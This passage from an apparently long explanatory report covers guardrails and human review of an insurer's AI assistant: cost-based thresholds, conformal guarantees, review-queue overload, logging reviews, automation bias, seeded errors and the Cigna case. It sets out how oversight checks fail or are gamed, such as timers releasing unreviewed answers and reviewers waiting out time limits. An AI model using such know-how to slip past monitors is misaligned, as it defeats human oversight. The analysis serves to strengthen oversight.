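The ranking can also draw on earlier reviews. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) ranks a model's classifications of patients' treatments by how often physicians agreed on comparable cases. In a simulation, this method required 28% less review to reach a 5% residual error than ranking by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than reviewing at random. The insurer could similarly rank a new answer about burst pipes by how often reviewers rejected earlier answers on the subject.

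### Setting the threshold from costs

To choose a point on the curve, the insurer needs to know what a released error and a review each cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is faulty, *L* the loss if a faulty answer goes out, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the probability that the answer is still faulty after review. Releasing the answer costs *pL* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when

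p > c / L + r

Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer makes no mistakes and *L* is 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that, under this rule, a classifier should decline to decide when its highest probability is at most 1 − c.

Suppose a three-minute review costs the insurer £2, a released fault costs £100 on average, and 1% of answers are still faulty after review. The insurer should then review answers with more than a 3% chance of a fault. In its labelled sample, 1.0%, 2.2% and 18.2% of the answers in the three groups were faulty, so only the group with the 18.2% rate qualifies. If a fault cost £1,000, the threshold would fall to 1.2% and the middle group would qualify too, although its rate is uncertain because it is based on only four faults.

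The loss depends on the subject, so the insurer could set a lower threshold for questions about floods than for questions about changing an address. It can also depend on the answer given. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, sets a much lower limit on the risk of error when the model predicts a safe day. For the insurer, an answer of "you're covered" deserves similar caution.

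The rule needs a calibrated probability. The insurer's raw scores average 0.10 even in the safest group, so with a 3% limit the rule would send a typical answer from that group for review.

It also treats *r* as fixed, which can't hold for very safe answers. If an answer had a 0.5% chance of a fault before review and a 1% chance afterwards, the review would have made it worse. It is more realistic to suppose that reviewers catch a share *k* of faulty answers at any level of risk. Review then pays when

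p > c / (kL)

If reviewers catch only half the faults, an answer has to be twice as risky to justify the cost of reading it.

### Conformal thresholds and their guarantee

A threshold that looks good on one labelled sample may have been lucky. Conformal methods add a margin to allow for luck. In the version that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes, a company chooses a target error rate α for released answers and an acceptable chance δ of missing that target. For each possible threshold, it calculates

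upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where *n* is the number of labelled answers that the threshold would release. The company starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step, stops at the first one whose upper bound exceeds α, and uses the last one that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average error rate among released answers is then no higher than α. The guarantee covers only the average, so it could hold even if every answer about empty houses were wrong.

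At the insurer's threshold of 0.80, the observed error rate is 10 in 780, or 1.3%. With δ at 10%, the margin is 4.4 percentage points and the upper bound is 5.7%, which is higher than the error rate with no guardrail. Kotte also uses a formula that gives a bound of 3.2% by using the low variance of rare errors. An exact binomial calculation, for a single threshold fixed in advance, gives just under 2%. All three bounds are valid for the same data, so anyone comparing suppliers' certified error rates needs to know which formula each supplier used.

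Some targets are out of reach without a lot of review. If the error rate before review is μ, any method has to hold back at least this share of the answers:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

To cut its error rate from 5% to 1%, the insurer would have to hold back at least 4% of answers for review, and 4% would be enough only if its score ranked the answers perfectly. With its actual score, the insurer holds back 22% of answers and still has an error rate of 1.3%.

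The guarantee assumes that the labelled answers and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A new policy wording or a new model can break this assumption. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives also failed in 14. A monitor that received the correct label for every answer avoided false assurance by certifying none of the 16, but a company with all those labels would have little need for a guardrail.

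*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies conformal methods to language models that pick the best of several responses. The method first produces a shortlist that, with high probability, contains the response people prefer. It then picks one automatically if a second test certifies the choice, and otherwise can escalate the decision. Mohri and Hashimoto's Conformal Factuality (2024) makes a claim less specific until it meets a correctness guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), which describes Conformal Factuality, tunes its own threshold on held-out data but expressly claims no conformal guarantee. A supplier's statement that it tuned a threshold on held-out data is therefore not a guarantee.

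### Testing a claim of "zero hallucination"

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim than any conformal guarantee. They work at FlowX.AI, which makes the platform they describe. The six layers of their design, HALO, cover retrieval from approved documents, limits on what the model can do, output checks, abstention, tracing and continuous monitoring. If the system cannot ground a document's key fields in the source, it withholds the result and sends the document to a person.

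One check searches the source document for each extracted value. Suppose an invoice gives a total of €1,234.56 and the model returns €1,243.56. The software doesn't find €1,243.56 next to "Total Due", so it lowers the confidence score from 1.00 to 0.30 and sends the document for review, even if the model's own confidence was high.

The paper illustrates the full system with a hypothetical case about an insurer. Even in this case, after the system has corrected itself, the model's hallucination rate is 8% and its correctness is 0.88, below the stated objective of 0.90.

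The measured results come from a separate, simplified implementation, tested on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. The source-matching check missed about 16% of the faulty answers (recall of 0.842), and more than 1,100 of the roughly 1,900 answers it flagged were sound (precision of 0.415). When the test held back the least grounded half of the answers, 24% of the rest still contained hallucinations. The check did much better on text written from structured records (F1 of 0.776) than on summaries or answers to questions (F1 of about 0.34). If the overall rates held at the insurer, about 63,000 answers a month would go to review, enough work for 22 people, and about 770 faulty answers would still pass.

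Răduță and colleagues argue that when independent layers are combined, the share of hallucinations that escape is the product of the layers' miss rates. Their one test of a combination does not support this. A language model judge ranked the answers better (AUROC of about 0.84) than the source-matching check (0.64), and averaging the two scores was slightly worse than using the judge alone. They suggest that a better way of combining the scores might help. They also acknowledge that some hallucinations will escape and that they tested only two of the six layers. The title describes the design's goal, and none of the experiments came close to zero hallucinations.

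### When the queue is longer than the working day

At three minutes each, the 21,624 flagged answers would take about 1,081 hours to review. If each reviewer works 140 hours a month, the insurer would need 7.7 reviewers. It has four, with 560 hours between them. They can spend 93 seconds on each flagged answer, or spend the full three minutes on 11,200 answers and leave the other 10,424 unread.

In 93 seconds a reviewer may have time to read the answer but not section 9, and the records would still list every flagged answer as reviewed by a person. If the reviewers instead spend three minutes on each answer and choose flagged answers at random, they will read about 2,010 of the 3,880 faulty ones and leave the other 1,870 unread, along with about 8,550 sound ones.

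| What happens to the other 10,424 | Flagged faults that reach customers | What customers experience |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer holds them | None while it holds them | About 8,550 wait for a sound answer |
| A timer releases them | About 1,870 | They wait, then get an unreviewed answer |
| A higher threshold passes them | At most about 1,870 if the score ranks no worse than chance | They get an unreviewed answer at once |

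The figures in the table depend on reviewers catching every faulty answer they read properly. Under all three policies, 970 faulty answers with low scores also go out, along with about 150 that the guardrail never checked.

Holding the rest protects customers from false promises, but the backlog grows by 10,424 answers every month. After three months it would exceed 31,000, and a newly held answer would wait nearly three months if reviewers took the oldest first. Many customers would give up and call, which would move the work to other staff.

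A timer keeps the queue short by letting nearly half the flagged answers through without review, and the customers who receive those answers still have to wait for the timer to run out.

Raising the threshold until the check flags only 11,200 answers avoids the wait. It may also let fewer faults through, because reviewers read the answers with the highest scores. If those answers contained 70% of the faults flagged at the lower threshold, about 1,160 faults would go out instead of 1,870. But the check would record the other 10,424 answers as passed, and the company could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every flagged answer, whereas with a timer the records would show that the software had released flagged answers unreviewed.

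The insurer can get the benefits of both by keeping 0.80 as the threshold for flagging and setting a higher one for review. Answers that score between the two thresholds go out at once and are logged as "flagged, not reviewed". For questions about cover, the assistant could quote the relevant section of the policy instead of giving its own answer. This takes no reviewer time, but when the assistant's own answer was sound, the customer would get a less helpful one.

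The order of the queue also matters. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, with time for *k* reviews, reviewing the *k* cases with the largest expected savings minimizes expected cost. Each extra review is expected to save no more than the one before, so the insurer's fifth reviewer should be worth more than its eighth.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add the ease of correcting an error:

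review value = (risk × ease of correction × severity) / cost of review

They tested this on 720 answers, half of them with planted errors, and reviewers could read only 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unread, close to the lowest share possible. But software could correct about 102 of the errors in the review-value queue from the source, compared with about 43 in the risk queue.

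But the second queue left more of the severe errors unread. In the run that the paper breaks down by type, the queue omitted every answer that overstated the scope of its source, which is the kind of error in the burst-pipe answer. The main measure also does not count withholding a wrong answer as a success, although an insurer's reviewer can do that without knowing the right one. Ranking answers by the probability of a fault multiplied by the loss would suit the insurer better.

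Park and colleagues also measure the share of all wrong answers that nobody reviews. At the insurer, that share is about 60% when reviewers read 11,200 flagged answers chosen at random. It would still be about 22% if eight reviewers read every flagged answer, because they would not see the faults that the check passed or never examined.

### Reading the review records

A record that the system sent an answer for review does not show that anybody read it. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) lists default telemetry for a system that routes customer-support tickets, which includes a confidence value and an attribute called `should_escalate` but nothing that shows whether a review followed. The insurer should record when each answer joined the queue, when a reviewer opened it and decided on it, when it went to the customer, and whether a reviewer or the timer released it.

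If the insurer uses a timer, the month looks like this:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent for review | 21,624 / 100,000 | 21.6% |
| Review rate | 11,200 / 100,000 | 11.2% |
| Sent answers reviewed before release | 11,200 / 21,624 | 51.8% |
| Sent answers released by timeout | 10,424 / 21,624 | 48.2% |

An answer counts as reviewed before release only if the reviewer's decision was recorded before the answer was released. If reviewers check answers after the timer has released them, the review rate rises without protecting the customers who received those answers.

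If the insurer holds answers indefinitely until they are reviewed, the average waiting time for completed reviews leaves out answers still in the queue, some of which may have waited longest. The insurer should also report how long the oldest answer in the queue has been waiting. If a timer instead releases unreviewed answers after four hours, no answer waits longer than that, however overloaded the reviewers are, so the share of answers released by the timer is more useful than waiting times.

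While the queue is overloaded, the review rate mostly measures staffing. Four reviewers will read 11,200 answers whether the check flags 21,624 or 15,000. Now suppose that the next month also has 100,000 answers, but the system sends only 8,000 for review, and the review rate falls to 8%. The assistant may have improved, the trigger may have broken, or somebody may have quietly raised the threshold. The saved check records help to separate these causes:

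| Cause | Recorded threshold | Saved scores of 0.80 or more | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 0.80 | About 8,000 | Coverage still 97% |
| Check no longer runs on some answers | 0.80 | About 8,000 | Coverage falls |
| Flagged answers no longer reach the queue | 0.80 | About 21,600 | Flagged answers have no review identifier |
| Raised threshold | Above 0.80 | About 21,600 | A change in the configuration history |

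The most useful test is to recount the saved scores at the old threshold. If about 21,600 answers still reach 0.80, the answers have probably not improved, and the fall came from the threshold or the routing. If only about 8,000 do and coverage has held, rescoring the stored old answers shows whether the check has changed. If it hasn't, the new answers do score as safer, but customers may be asking easier questions, or the assistant may be making mistakes that the check can't detect. To find out whether fewer answers are faulty, people have to label a random sample that includes answers the check passed.

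## Telling whether human reviewers actually review

The insurer's records list 11,200 reviewed answers for the month, each with a reviewer's decision. But a reviewer can enter a decision with one click, without reading the answer. To tell whether reviewers read the answers, the insurer has to record how they carried out each review and know the right decision for at least some answers.

### What to log for each review

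The record for the burst-pipe answer might look like this:

```
review_id        R-20418
request_id       7f3a-0192
reviewer         3
shown            question, answer, score, links to sections 4 and 9
opened           10:14:05
decided          10:17:20
active_seconds   148
source_opened    section 9, for 61 seconds
batch            no
decision         changed
edit             "two months" became "up to 30 days"; hotel sentence deleted
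reason           contradicts section 9; hotel not in policy
```

The reviewer had the answer open for 195 seconds and was active for 148 of them. Software can count a second as active if the review page is in front and the reviewer has scrolled, typed or moved the mouse in the last 30 seconds or so. Active time is an estimate, since someone can read a long paragraph without touching anything.

The "shown" field matters because a record of an approval may not show what information the reviewer had, as the Mondaq commentary points out. If the screen displayed only the answer and a score, the reviewer could not have found the 30-day limit. The "source opened" field shows whether the reviewer followed the link to the policy, but not whether she read the right paragraph.

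The insurer should keep the text before and after each edit. Correcting a comma and deleting a false promise both count as overrides, and only the text shows which happened. Reasons for overrides are easier to count if reviewers choose them from a short list, but a reviewer in a hurry may always choose the first one.

The batch field records whether the reviewer decided several answers with one click. If she did, the answers share a single decision time. Software that divides this time equally among them will give each answer a duration that nobody measured.

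### Where averages mislead

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 answers. She approves 30 within two seconds each, spends three minutes on each of another 65, and leaves the other five open for an hour each while she does something else.

| Reviews | Time open for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| 65 | 3 minutes | 195 minutes |
| 5 | 60 minutes | 300 minutes |

The median is three minutes, which is what the insurer planned for, and it would not change if the number of two-second approvals rose to 49. The mean is almost five minutes because the five idle tabs account for 60% of the total time. A manager who saw only these two figures might conclude that the reviewer was unusually thorough.

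If the software counted three active minutes for each idle tab, the mean would fall to about two minutes. The two-second approvals would still be hard to notice in an average, so the insurer should plot the whole distribution and report the share of approvals too quick to be real reviews, broken down by hour. If most of the quick approvals come after 4 p.m., the likely cause is the size of the queue.

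### The shortest plausible review

The insurer can estimate the least time a review could take from the number of words and a fast reading speed:

least plausible duration = words to read / fastest plausible reading speed

The burst-pipe answer has about 40 words. If nobody on the insurer's team can read and understand policy language faster than 400 words a minute, reading the answer takes at least six seconds, so someone who approved it after two seconds didn't review it. The insurer can check the assumed speed by timing its reviewers on sample texts, and it should set the speed high enough that it doesn't wrongly accuse a fast reader.

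Checking the answer against the policy adds to the reading time. If sections 4 and 9 total 600 words, reading them takes another 90 seconds, for a total of 96, slightly more than the 93 seconds available per answer if the four reviewers tried to read every flagged answer. An approval after 40 seconds is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the check, because someone who has read section 9 fifty times this week may know the 30-day limit by heart.

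The minimum applies only to approvals, because a reviewer can reject an answer as soon as she reaches a false sentence but has to read all of it to approve it. The insurer should also check that the timer started when the text first appeared. If the queue previews the full answer, a reviewer may read it there, then open and approve it in two seconds.

The minimum time for a proper review differs between jobs. Airport security officers decide "within seconds" whether an X-ray image of a bag shows a prohibited item, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. A company therefore has to define what a review involves before it can work out the minimum time for one.

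The length of a review can show that the reviewer didn't read the answer, but not that they read it carefully. If they spent less time than it takes to read the answer, they did not review it, whatever decision they recorded. A long review may still have been careless because the reviewer was tired, distracted or reading the wrong section.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute about review times concerns doctors at the American health insurer Cigna and a rule-based system, not a language model. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum on the system, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for a given diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, it went to a Cigna doctor for a denial on medical grounds.

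According to internal documents the reporters saw, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared such cases.

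Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that describing its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It declined to answer further questions about the process.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents in a May 2023 letter, which ProPublica also reported. The committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. It suggested that PxDx denials might be wrong as often. The comparison is weak, because the denials were of a different kind and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would have revealed few of the doctors' mistakes.

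Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The judge had to take the patients' factual allegations as true at this stage, and on that basis he wrote that a doctor "cannot even provide oversight" of the algorithm at an average of 1.2 seconds per request. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six patients from the case because he found that PxDx had not been used on their claims.

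Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It states that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

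The two sides disagree about both what the doctors had to review and how long they took. Comparing two codes takes much less time than reading a patient's file. But even by Cigna's description, a doctor had several items to consider, and 1.2 seconds is very little time to do so. An average can't show whether a doctor reviewed a particular patient's claim, since some doctors may have signed batches in a moment and looked at other claims properly. Records like the insurer's, with a time for each claim and a mark on each batch, would come much closer to showing this.

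### What an override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of reviewed answers that the reviewer changes or rejects. A rate near zero may mean that nearly all the answers were sound, or that reviewers approved them out of habit. A high rate may mean that reviewers caught many faulty answers, rewrote sound ones to suit their taste, or rejected anything they were unsure of to protect themselves.

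The ambiguity comes from having one measurement and three unknowns:

override rate = *q* × *k* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

Here *q* is the share of reviewed answers that are faulty, *k* is the share of those that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of sound answers that they change or reject. At the insurer, *q* is about 18% if the error rates from OpenAI's test hold. An override rate of 12% could then come from reviewers who catch 60% of the faults and change or reject 1.5% of the sound answers, or equally from reviewers who catch 30% and change or reject 8%.

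A very low override rate is more informative if the insurer trusts its figure for *q*. If 18% of the queue is faulty, reviewers who override 1% of answers catch at most about one fault in eighteen. But companies often estimate *q* from the reviewers' own decisions. Reviewers who approve everything then make it look as if the check raises only false alarms, and the company may raise the threshold and send fewer answers for review.

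Permission requests from AI agents show the same ambiguity. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic says most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, which would justify a high approval rate, but it also suspects that users approve out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

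A test with commands known to be dangerous can separate the two readings. According to the developer blog Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, habit explains the fall from 17% to 5% better than a lack of skill does.

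The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything they see. Plans are longer and less frequent than permission requests, though, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The insurer could make a similar comparison between override rates on the first and last fifty answers of a shift. If the software assigns answers to the queue at random, the share of faulty answers should be about the same at both ends of the shift, so a steep fall in the override rate would suggest that reviewers were catching fewer of them.

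### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer can also read an answer carefully and approve it because it sounds right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, summarises the research on people and distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not point out.

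The insurer's reviewers could make both kinds of error. A reviewer who accepts the false statement about the empty house because it is fluently written makes an error of commission. If the screen highlights only that statement, she may correct it and overlook the promise of a hotel in the next sentence, which is an error of omission. People also tend to stop relying on a warning after seeing many false alarms, and 82% of the answers flagged at the insurer are sound.

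The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The insurer's form could similarly discourage reviewers from rejecting if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason.

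Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the machine's advice.

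Two experiments from 2026 suggest how large the effect is. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists made an assessment, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. One group switched to an incorrect AI recommendation 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. This experiment did not measure errors of omission.

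These rates may understate the problem at the insurer, because the participants formed their own judgment before they saw the machine's. The insurer's reviewers see the assistant's answer first and may never form a separate view. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. The insurer could show the reviewer the customer's question and the relevant section, ask whether the pipe is covered, and then show the assistant's answer. That would take longer, so it may suit only the riskiest questions.

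Explanations are a less certain remedy because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph with the 30-day limit would probably help more than a general explanation of the check's 0.91 score. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions from language models, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

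*AI Consilium* also summarises trials of doctors working with language models. In a 2025 trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources. Neither trial showed a clear advantage for doctors with AI over the AI alone. These doctors were using a model to help with their own decisions, not reviewing finished answers, but the results still give the insurer reason to test whether its reviewers improve on the assistant.

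### When faults are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) attributes this in airport screening to a shift in how readily officers report a threat. After a thousand harmless bags, an officer needs stronger evidence to stop the next one.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each answer gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve for sound answers and another for faulty ones, with the same spread, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. The reviewer rejects an answer when her impression exceeds a certain bar. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should set the bar this far above the average for sound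 answers:

bar = *d* / 2 + ln((1 − *q*) / *q*) / *d*

As the share of faulty answers *q* falls, the bar rises. With *d* = 2, the results are:

| Share of the queue that is faulty | Faulty answers she rejects | Sound answers she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 18% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 32% | 1% |

The reviewer's skill and effort are the same in every row. She misses more faults in the last row because rejecting a suspicious answer is usually a mistake when nearly all answers are sound. Real reviewers may change how readily they reject answers by more or less than this. The calculation also treats missed faults and needless rejections as equally bad, but the insurer loses far more from a false promise than from a needless rejection, so it should tell its reviewers to reject more readily.

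As a company improves its assistant and faulty answers become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, even though fewer reach customers overall.

### Seeded errors

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of bags. The security officer decides whether the bag contains a threat and then gets feedback. This makes targets less rare and lets the airport measure each officer's hit rate, the share of inserted threats that the officer detects. The average hit rate was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose hit rate is too low have to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

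The insurer can also test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are faulty answers it deliberately places in their queue. (Probes test the automated check instead.) To make one, it can take a correct answer from an old conversation, remove the customer's details, and change "30 days" to "two months". A second person should confirm that the altered answer is wrong, or a reviewer who rightly approves it will appear to have missed an error. The software must also keep every seeded answer from reaching a customer, whatever the reviewer decides.

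Suppose the insurer mixes 200 seeded errors into the month's queue. At three minutes each they take ten hours, which it pays for as overtime so that its reviewers still read 11,200 real answers. The reviewers catch 120 of the 200, a catch rate of 60%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.068

The catch rate for errors like these is therefore plausibly between 53% and 67%. If the insurer had used only 20 seeds and the reviewers had caught 12, the interval would have been about 39% to 81%, which is too wide to be much use.

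The earlier calculations were based on reviewers catching all of the roughly 2,010 faulty answers among the 11,200 they reviewed. If the seeds resemble real faults, reviewers caught about 1,206 (60%) of these and approved about 804. The interval for the approved faults runs from roughly 670 to 940.

At the costs assumed earlier, a review by someone who catches 60% of faults is worth its cost only if the answer has more than a 3.3% chance of a fault. The threshold would be 2% for a reviewer who catches every fault.

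The insurer has to read the catch rate alongside the override rate, because a reviewer who rejected 60% of all answers at random would also catch about 60% of the seeds. If the reviewers override only 12% of ordinary answers, they aren't rejecting at random. The catch rate doesn't prove carelessness, since the careful reviewer in the signal detection example would also catch about 60% of the faulty answers in a queue where 18% are faulty. The review times for the 80 missed seeds can help explain the misses. If the reviewers approved most of those seeds in two seconds, they didn't read them. If they spent three minutes on each and opened section 9, the insurer should look at training, screen layout and policy wording.

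The insurer should leave seeded answers out of its ordinary statistics. Otherwise the 120 correct rejections would raise the override rate.

### Seeds that mislead

Seeded errors overstate the catch rate if reviewers can tell they were seeded. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 security officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with a weapon projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a weapon projected into a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still serves its purpose, because officers found two-thirds of the images realistic.

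The insurer's seeds might stand out because they quote last year's policy or always arrive on Monday morning. If 68 of the 200 were recognisable and the reviewers caught all of them, they caught only 52 of the remaining 132, or 39%. The insurer can test for this by asking a few reviewers afterwards to pick out the seeds from a mixed set. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the seeds are probably well disguised.

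A set of seeds can also be unrepresentative even if each seed is realistic. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's seeds contained a wrong figure and the reviewers caught 80 of them, while the other 100 contained an invented promise and the reviewers caught 40. The overall catch rate is 60%. But if four-fifths of the real faults in the queue are invented promises and the rest are wrong figures, the reviewers catch only about 48% of real faults. A careless set of seeds will probably contain too many wrong figures, because making one only requires changing a number. It is better to match the mix of faults found in real answers and to report the catch rate for each kind.

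Seeding too many faulty answers would change the behaviour the insurer is trying to measure. If half the queue were seeded, reviewers would expect faults and look harder. Adding 200 seeded answers to 11,200 real ones raises the faulty share only from about 18% to 19%, so the effect should be small.

### Blind second review

A second reviewer can check real answers, which avoids the problem of artificial ones. The software sends her a random sample of reviewed answers but hides the first reviewer's decision, edit and reason, because she might simply agree if she saw them. A third person then settles the disagreements and confirms the faults both reviewers agree on.

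Suppose the sample has 400 answers. The first reviewers found 43 real faults, the second reviewers also found 43, and 26 of these were the same. The first reviewers therefore caught 26 of the 43 faults that somebody else found independently, which is again about 60%. The sample's total number of faults can also be estimated:

43 × 43 / 26 ≈ 71

The two groups found 60 different faults between them, so about 11 probably escaped both. This estimate holds only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and they usually aren't. An invented promise that sounds plausible to one reviewer will often sound plausible to another, so both miss it. The estimated total of 71 faults is then too low, and the estimated catch rate of 60% is too high. High agreement between two reviewers is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

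A blind second review also reveals sound answers that the first reviewer rejected, which seeded errors can't do. Reviewing 400 answers at three minutes each takes 20 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. The insurer could run seeded errors every month and a blind second review every quarter. If the two give very different catch rates, the seeded errors are probably too easy or too unusual.

### Gaming and surveillance

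Once reviewers know that the insurer investigates approvals made in under six seconds, they can wait for seven. They can also open section 9 without reading it, or nudge the mouse while they look at their phones. A spike in review times just above six seconds suggests that reviewers are waiting out the limit. Software that disables the approve button for the first six seconds will produce the same spike without making anybody read, so the spike will no longer help identify reviewers who are only waiting.

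Pressure can distort the records in the other direction too. Cigna gave its doctors scorecards that showed how fast they worked, and a reviewer whose manager praises speed has a reason to approve quickly. Review times are most useful if nobody's pay or ranking depends on them. If reviewers can't recognise seeded errors, the catch rate is harder to game than review times, because waiting doesn't help them find the errors.

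A more serious objection is that these checks amount to surveillance of staff. The records show when each reviewer worked, how fast she read and when she stopped moving the mouse. Seeded errors are tests she doesn't know she is taking. Such monitoring can make reviewers anxious and resentful, and it may drive away the experienced ones the insurer most needs.

The insurer needs to collect only times and events from the review page, not keystrokes, camera images or activity in other programs. It can delete individual times once it has calculated the monthly distribution. It can tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors without telling them which answers contain them, and it can respond to a low catch rate with training, as airports do, instead of punishment.

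Comparing individual reviewers would be unfair and unpleasant. If each reviewer gets 50 seeds, one might catch 25 and another 33, and that difference could easily be chance. Reporting only team results avoids some of this, but with only four reviewers, everyone may still guess whose results lowered the average.

Reviewers benefit from the records too. If a manager ignores the queue and blames a reviewer for approving the burst-pipe answer, the reviewer can use the records to show that the insurer gave her 93 seconds for a task that takes three minutes.

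## Measuring what the guardrail misses

A guardrail's log identifies only the faults that its check detected. If the burst-pipe answer had scored 0.12 instead of 0.91, the log would show it as one more passed answer. Someone has to read answers that passed the check to find such faults.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, an assistant that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. Its quality gate flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, but human review of them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many of the defects the gate missed were visible only across several messages. In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through and told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. The people who label the insurer's answers should therefore see the whole conversation, because "Yes, you're covered" may look sound to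 someone who hasn't read that the house has been empty since March.

A file of known failures can't show all that a guardrail misses, because it leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Mola, Guo and Potts explain in *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* that the monitoring company Datadog tests its guardrail on labelled conversations, some simulated and some real, and adds new ones when anomalies appear. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates precision and recall from a labelled file that the user supplies. Such files are still useful for comparing two versions of a check.

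### Auditing the passed answers

The most direct remedy is a random audit. The insurer's check passed 75,376 answers this month. The insurer draws 1,000 of them at random, and experts label each one against the policy documents without seeing its score. They find 13 faulty answers, or 1.3%. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small proportions, gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2.2%. Applied to all the passed answers, the rate gives

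missed faulty answers ≈ 75,376 × 0.013 ≈ 980

with a range of roughly 570 to 1,670. The flagged answers include 3,880 faulty ones, so

recall ≈ 3,880 / (3,880 + 980) ≈ 80%

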